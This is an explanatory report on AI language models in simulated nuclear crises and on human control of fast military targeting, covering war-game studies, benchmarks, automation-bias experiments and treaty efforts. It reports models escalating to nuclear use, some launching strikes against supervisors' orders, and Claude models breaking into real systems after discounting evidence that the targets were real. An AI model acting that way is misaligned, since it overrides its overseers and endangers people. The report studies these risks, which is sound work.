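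This result supports the worry about leaders who think they are running out of time, because the deadline meant that waiting on turn 15 would lose everything. It is not evidence about decision speed, since a turn in the game has no length and the rules did not give the models less time to think on the last turn than on the first. It therefore does not support the separate worry about machines that react too fast for anyone to stop them.

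The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the stories that came with them. In one scenario, players were told that an enemy nuclear strike was probably hours away, that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate", and that hesitation meant annihilation. In Ellsberg's model of critical risk, a calm and rational person who believed all this would strike too. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect of time. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, which supports his interpretation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

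Even in that scenario, not every model attacked. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear strike by turn 4 of its game against GPT-5.2. Claude received the same warning in a game against Gemini, which Claude went on to win. It noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by sending its forces back to their original positions. Its reasoning was close to that of Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a warning of an American missile attack in 1983.

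### Two studies from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-known experiment with AI models in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which included trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a peaceful world, after an invasion and after a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times.

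Rivera and colleagues gave every action a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, even in the peaceful scenario, and tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare, and sharp escalations were hard to predict. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, escalated the most. Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately because nobody is likely to deploy such a model.

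The other study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people. National security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models simulated players' responses to it. The March 2024 version involved 107 experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they were very sensitive to changes in the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful with nuclear weapons than models. The comparison is still valuable because most of these experiments have no human players, and without them nobody can tell whether a high rate of escalation comes from the model or from a scenario that would push anyone to escalate.

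Later tests based on similar simulations have produced mixed evidence about how worrying the results are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reached a more reassuring result. They repeated the peaceful-world version of the Rivera experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral and tried two simple changes. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and asked the model to think about particular risks before it acted.

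| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation added | Not given | 8% |
| Model asked to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last change, there were no nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in these games is not a fixed property of the model. But if fifty extra words can reduce escalation, a different fifty can presumably increase it, and an officer in a hurry may not choose them carefully. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave away its territory on the first day would have scored very well.

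### The CSIS benchmarks

CSIS has tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of games. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, a small Llama model from Meta escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

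*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a successor published in August 2026, used 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model was advising. Eight models each responded to every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

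Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. It averaged 31 percent when models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines. When advising China, for example, models often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

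The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different answer. Greater consistency did not always mean greater caution. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

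Scale AI co-wrote the study, though these results are hardly an advertisement for the planning agents it sells.

### Why the results differ so much

The benchmark's rate of below 2 percent is a share of answers, so it does not necessarily contradict Payne's finding of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. A chance of about 9 percent per choice would produce Payne's 95 percent. This is only a rough guide because the choices in a real game are not independent, but it shows how a model that rarely picks a nuclear strike could still use one in most long crises.

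Differences between the scenarios account for the rest of the gap. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision under extreme conditions. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and a launch would win the game immediately. The instructions said the leadership expected to win and mentioned neither ethics nor civilians. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without a launch. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

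Because three of these studies used GPT-5.2, they allow a direct comparison.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2026 | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Game of up to 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

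Small changes to the prompt also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs of the version in which it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese runs. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. An instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 percent. Neither instruction changed the military situation. A figure for how often AI uses nuclear weapons therefore means very little without the prompt that produced it.

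### Objections and replies

Models may behave differently in a simulated crisis because they take it for fiction. Touchent found good evidence for this. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly about nuclear use. When he presented the same decision as a move in a board game, all nine models played. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioning a simulation, although a model might still guess that it was in one.

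If models are more aggressive when they think they are playing, the experiments overstate how aggressive they would be in a crisis they knew was real. But a model may not recognize a real crisis. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 did so partly because they discounted evidence that the targets were real. A model advising a headquarters could make the same mistake, especially since armed forces run exercises on realistic data.

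The options a model is given can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control, where the original options were only cooperation or refusal, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. So a model that seems to reject arms control may have chosen refusal only because it could not propose conditions. On escalation, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, and most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already listed.

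Payne's accident rule attracted similar criticism. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, pointed out that his accidents could only make a move more severe. The post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne treats GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out war that it never chose. Payne does state in the paper that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, but elsewhere he wrongly describes the model as having "proved willing" to go that far. The objection weakens the finding about battlefield weapons much less, since models often chose those deliberately.

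Payne also anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting steered the models towards Cold War behaviour. He points out that each model played both countries, and that the three models behaved very differently given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the setting didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show that the models would have been as aggressive under rules that rewarded compromise.

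In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with war games, object to simulating crises with AI models. They argue that war games exist to study human judgment, so a game between models shows only how models behave. They are not surprised that models escalate, since the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach a model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

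Payne agrees that his games are about "machine psychology", but he also hopes that models could help researchers study real crises once someone has carefully compared them with people. Panda and Reddie are right to doubt that for now. Their objection matters less to an armed force about to put a model in its headquarters, because the force needs to know how the model behaves.

The most obvious objection to these simulations is that no state is known to let a model decide on war, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. Payne writes that nobody proposes to hand such decisions to models, but he and the other researchers worry about the advice models give. A model that drafts a commander's options can include a nuclear threat, and Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to approve its suggestions with little thought. Finding out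 whether they would requires experiments with people.

### RAND's war game and the effect of speed

A war game with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), addressed speed more directly. The report came from RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the American government. Players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much those systems did by themselves. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, which could be dangerous because an enemy may not be able to see a software setting until the weapon fires.

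A single game can show that something is possible and how it might happen, but not how likely it is. Other players might have avoided the escalation, and the same players might have escalated with slower machines. The outcome also depended on how the game's designers expected autonomous weapons to behave, and in 2020 they had little experience to draw on.

A proper test of whether speed causes escalation would compare fast and slow versions of the same crisis. In a hypothetical example, 40 teams play the crisis, and for half of them the machines have to wait ten minutes before firing. If 15 of the 20 fast games escalated out of control and only five of the 20 slow ones did, that would be strong evidence that speed was the cause. RAND recommended more war games.

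The existing experiments with language models can't fill this gap, because running Payne's games on a faster computer wouldn't change the sort of choices the models make. In a real crisis, speed does harm mainly by leaving no time for checks between moves. An experiment could include this effect by running on a clock. Suppose a false alarm arrives at noon and the correction arrives at 12:10. A model that acts once an hour would see both before its next move, while one that acts every second could make 600 moves before it learned of the mistake.

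### What remains untested

In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026), a political scientist at RAND, proposes four hypotheses about strategy conducted by AI agents. He imagines a future in which the speed of models would matter much more. Governments would rely on models to compete with other governments' models, and the models would trade dozens of moves a day and constantly probe for an advantage. Mazarr expects that even models that understand the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral, and that leaders might be afraid to take back control because they would fall behind.

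Mazarr tried some scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and he calls the results anecdotal. Payne's games offer some support for the idea of a spiral. In one game, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then escalated sharply on the same turn.

Nobody has properly tested the idea of constant manoeuvre. The countries in Rivera's simulation acted once per simulated day, and Payne's models had to wait for each turn. A real agent could move at 3:00, see the response and move again at 3:01. This speed might make a crisis worse, because small provocations could accumulate before anyone noticed. It might also make a crisis safer, if the models could test each other's intentions with small, reversible steps instead of making one large, risky move per turn.

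Mazarr's prediction about frightened leaders is further from being tested. Payne's and Rivera's games had no president who could overrule the model and no general to warn him that a pause would be fatal, so adding a faster model to them would not show how such a president would act.

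## Can people stay in control when machines set the pace?

People can keep control of a fast campaign if, before it starts, they check targets and limit what machines may attack. Reviewing each strike as it comes up works less well, because a busy reviewer can approve a target without checking it. American rules leave commanders a lot of discretion, and no treaty deals specifically with military AI.

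### How long a reviewer has

At 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace of the Iran war's first day, one person reviewing them all without sleep would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes each per target:

time per target = reviewers on duty × hours / number of targets = 20 × 24 / 1,000 = 0.48 hours

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Reviewers need sleep, so 20 people on 12-hour shifts means ten on duty. Targets don't arrive evenly either, and an attacker usually wants to hit as many as possible before the enemy can react. But staff can review fixed targets, such as runways, weeks ahead, which leaves more time for those that turn up on the day. (The staffing numbers are invented.)

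| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, around the clock | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, around the clock | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two shifts | 14 minutes |
| Two shifts, half the strikes in the first four hours | 5 minutes in those hours |
| Two shifts, 900 targets reviewed in advance | 2 hours 24 minutes for each of the other 100 |

An average can also hide a shortage of one kind of specialist. If every target needs a lawyer's opinion that day and only two lawyers are on duty, each has less than three minutes per target, no matter how many analysts the headquarters adds.

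People who have enough time to check a target may still approve it without checking. Approval takes a click, while checking means comparing the recommendation with other evidence, such as a new photograph. An officer who sees only the software's summary could study it for 29 minutes without learning that the record behind it is nine years old. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) argues that someone who can't inspect the data behind a recommendation and has only seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment.

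### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers accept bad advice from a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or the enemy's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

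In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whose training was described as either extensive or unfinished. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or under and had some university education.

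For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures in the first row are lower than those in the second mainly because they also count rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make a mistake by following it. Cadets showed about half as much automation bias as the public on both measures.

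The last row is the researchers' measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice. It probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. Four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have had about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

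Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so might their skill at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, so skill is less likely to be the whole explanation. The results may also differ because the public took the test before ChatGPT was well known, and because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

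The most encouraging result is that cadets paid attention to testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had extensive training and 4.6 percent when it didn't, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. In a real headquarters, this habit helps only if officers get honest information about testing, which will be harder to get if the Pentagon waives tests to deploy models sooner.

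The study took a typical cadet 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how an officer would behave on the 300th target of a night shift. It also didn't test whether people miss a danger because the machine raises no alarm. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, participants had little chance to grow complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Making Maven more reliable could therefore lead officers to check its output less.

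Other military research is more limited. Paul Lushenko has surveyed cadets with Robert Sparrow and later ran a conjoint experiment in the American military, in which people judged descriptions whose details varied at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Such studies measure opinions, and people may act differently when they use an AI system. The researchers also warn against too much distrust. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

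*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research with a much more worrying result than the West Point study. In that research, people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that the West Point cadets had to answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, sees the software's label first.

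That suggests a simple safeguard, which is to hide the label on some targets until the analyst has made a judgment. The analyst would lose some of the time the software saves, so a headquarters might do this for one target in ten and for every building near homes. During exercises, it could also add known mistakes to the queue, as airports do with fake weapons on X-ray screens. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their commander has an estimate of how often they miss mistakes, which the number of approvals doesn't provide.

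Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down their reasoning, that colleagues regularly challenge it, and that headquarters practise working without AI. These habits would take up time mostly in training, when no enemy could exploit the delay.

### Fixing decisions before the operation

Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that people should make the important decisions before an operation starts. His model is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners had matched the weapons to the targets over several years, and the pilots carried out those choices.

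Oktenli contrasts this with the first day of the 2026 campaign, which included the strike on the school in Minab. He believes that shortening the targeting cycle removed the step where somebody would have checked whether the data was current. He wants NATO standards to require that check, with a record that others can inspect, however fast the operation.

He concedes that a few nuclear sites watched for years are much easier to strike accurately than 1,000 targets, and that no armed force can script every operation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what caused the Minab strike. If the school had been on a target list since long before the war, deciding in advance would have been part of the problem, because the decision would have been out of date.

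Oktenli's proposal therefore needs an expiry date for target checks. For example, a headquarters could strike a fixed target only if someone had checked it against a new image in the past seven days. At 20 minutes per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so waiting two more working days would probably have done them little harm.

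A defender facing a surprise attack has no such choice, nor does a crew hunting a launcher that will be gone in an hour. For these cases, commanders can approve a type of target in advance and set conditions, such as a minimum distance from houses. A script can also fail if the enemy does something unexpected. Iran's fighters never took off during the June 2025 attack, so the attack did not show how well the plan would have coped with resistance.

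### An ally's right to refuse

Countries that fight together have long used "red cards", which let a national commander refuse to take part in a strike that would break their country's rules. Oktenli points out that a red card is useless unless the commander has time to see the target, the evidence and the legal case. If a shared system goes from detection to attack in seconds, an ally may learn only afterwards that its radar guided a strike it would have refused.

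NATO allies have different rules on autonomous weapons. Oktenli (2026) notes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, while American policy allows autonomous weapons under conditions. NATO has principles for using AI responsibly, but they don't settle whose rule applies when two allies disagree. Oktenli suggests that each country enter its limits into the shared system in machine-readable form. The system would apply the strictest limit and record which one it used, and allies could use it in exercises to practise handling disagreements.

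Holding every ally to the strictest country's limit could be disastrous in missile defence. Suppose three allied ships share a network, and one country insists on approving every shot. If its approval takes 30 seconds and a missile is 40 seconds away, the interceptor may launch too late to save another country's ship. The allies could avoid this by agreeing on a separate rule for incoming missiles and using the strictest limit only for planned attacks.

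The objection about speed is less convincing for planned attacks. Waiting ten minutes for an ally's approval may let a target escape, but an ally that feels deceived might withdraw its aircraft or close its bases, which would slow the campaign far more. The allies could also let a cautious country withhold its own forces and data while the others go ahead. This is closer to a traditional red card, but it is harder to do once software has merged everyone's data.

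### Forced pauses

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Under this rule, credible evidence of grave harm to civilians would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system involved from similar missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. He takes the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service fails more often than an agreed limit. The law of war already requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Hudson's rule would extend the pause from a single attack to similar ones.

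How much this slows a force depends on how the force defines "similar". Hudson cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so switching it off everywhere might have stopped most of the campaign. Suppose a force strikes 325 targets a day, and 65 of them are fixed sites near homes or schools. Pausing strikes on those sites alone for five days would delay 65 strikes a day, or 325 over the five days, while the other 260 a day went ahead. Most of the delayed targets would still be there afterwards.

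An enemy could try to exploit the rule by faking evidence or by hiding launchers beside schools to put them off limits, so someone would need to judge the evidence quickly. The command that ordered the strike would be a poor choice because it has an interest in carrying on. An outside panel with 24 hours to decide would be harder to manipulate, and troops could still be allowed to defend themselves in the meantime.

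### Limits on targets, area and duration

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued since 2021 for limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, where, and for how long. It also wants a ban on those that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain.

Limiting the area a weapon searches and the time it spends searching reduces mistakes because it encounters fewer things it could mistake for a target. Suppose one civilian lorry that looks like a missile launcher appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours will encounter six such lorries on average. One that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour will encounter an average of one in 20 flights.

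A time limit also makes it less likely that drones will act on a commander's decision after the facts behind it have changed. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a scout had seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether American rules let the drones hunt for tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit the wrong vehicle. With a short time limit, the commander would have to decide whether to continue the attack.

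Of these proposals, limits of this kind probably reduce speed the least, since a weapon can still act at machine speed within them. But the objection is still partly right, because an enemy who learns the limits can wait just outside them, and operators can't give a jammed drone a larger area. A side that confines its drones to ten square kilometres may therefore need more of them than one that lets them roam.

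### American rules

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already contains limits of this kind. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. But the commander chooses the time and area, and the directive sets no maximum for either. Just Security notes that the directive's main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. The United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason, but the flexibility makes the standard hard for an outsider to enforce.

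The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the review by senior officials when military need is urgent, but not the legal review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* concerns notifying Congress about such waivers. Notification gives lawmakers a chance to object, but it doesn't stop a waiver.

The Pentagon's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy. The White House memorandum that set the deadline also calls for a review every year and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't specify whether correction must be possible before a weapon fires or only afterwards.

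Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June, a week after the memorandum, about the danger of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to troops and allies if a new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego 2026). Revising too slowly is also a risk, because an old definition may no longer fit the technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. The directive would then cover decision-support systems like Maven, which it now leaves out. But applying every weapons rule to ordinary planning software could create so many trivial reviews that the important ones get too little attention.

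Congress was considering broader rules in 2026. If they became law, the next defence secretary couldn't rewrite them as they could a Pentagon directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate draft was more specific, that the House draft deferred more to the Pentagon, and that it was uncertain whether the proposals would become law. According to Hudson, the House bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences planning, target development and the choice of weapons.

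### International rules

The law of war binds every state, whether or not it uses AI. It requires forces to take all feasible precautions to verify their targets and reduce harm to civilians. What counts as feasible is open to argument, so an officer can claim that the pace of a battle made further checks impossible. Newer agreements deal with AI directly, but none is legally binding.

| Agreement | Who joined | What it covers |
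|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by October 2024, without China or Russia | Training, testing and responsible use |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | A large majority; Russia and North Korea voted against | International law and further discussion |
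| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | More than 110 states; the US and Russia voted against | Risks of AI in nuclear command and control |
| REAIM summit declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending, without the US or China | Principles for responsible military use |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | Drafting rules on autonomous weapons |

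The US–China statement matters because it came from two rivals, but it is narrow. A president with two minutes to approve a launch that software recommends is still formally in control of the decision. The statement also doesn't cover the software that interprets warnings, or the fear of a first strike that might make a leader hurry. It doesn't provide for inspections, and one of the two presidents has since left office.

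REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. Eighty-five countries attended the 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain, but fewer than half, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, signed its declaration. Voluntary principles can still help armed forces agree on training and testing. The Political Declaration, for example, calls on states to train people to resist automation bias. But voluntary principles don't reassure a government that fears a rival who hasn't signed.

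The talks closest to producing binding rules concern autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

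The convention works by consensus, so one government can block the other 127. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so.

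Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere without the United States and Russia, as other governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They would get clear rules sooner, but those rules wouldn't bind some of the states most likely to use the weapons. Governments also have to define what they are regulating, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that international talks still have no agreed definition. Even a strong treaty might not cover Maven, because people approve its targets.

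### Why software limits are hard to verify

A country is more likely to accept limits that slow it down if it can check that its rivals obey them too. Fujimoto and Benz explain how inspectors did this under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with equipment that measured neutrons. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce a result that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

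Even perfect knowledge of a drone's AI model might not show whether a person must approve its attacks, because that can depend on a setting. An update could remove the approval requirement the day after an inspector confirmed it. An inspection thorough enough to find hidden code might also reveal how to jam or deceive the weapon, so governments have a good reason to refuse one.

Records could help after an incident. A navy could keep a log of who approved each shot and give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. If a drone later sank a ship, the navy could show that it hadn't rewritten the log. But the log might have been incomplete from the start, and a government that had broken the rules would probably refuse to release it.

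Private companies also develop much of the technology, and it changes so fast that a definition could be obsolete before diplomats agree on it. Fujimoto and Benz therefore discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. For example, two navies might warn each other before testing armed drones, or keep a hotline open in case of accidents.

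Rules about physical behaviour are easier to check than rules about code. If two navies agreed to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from each other's ships, either side's radar could detect a violation without anyone inspecting the software. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need six minutes to cross that distance. That would give both crews some time to find out whether its approach was a mistake, and neither navy would have to slow down its computers.
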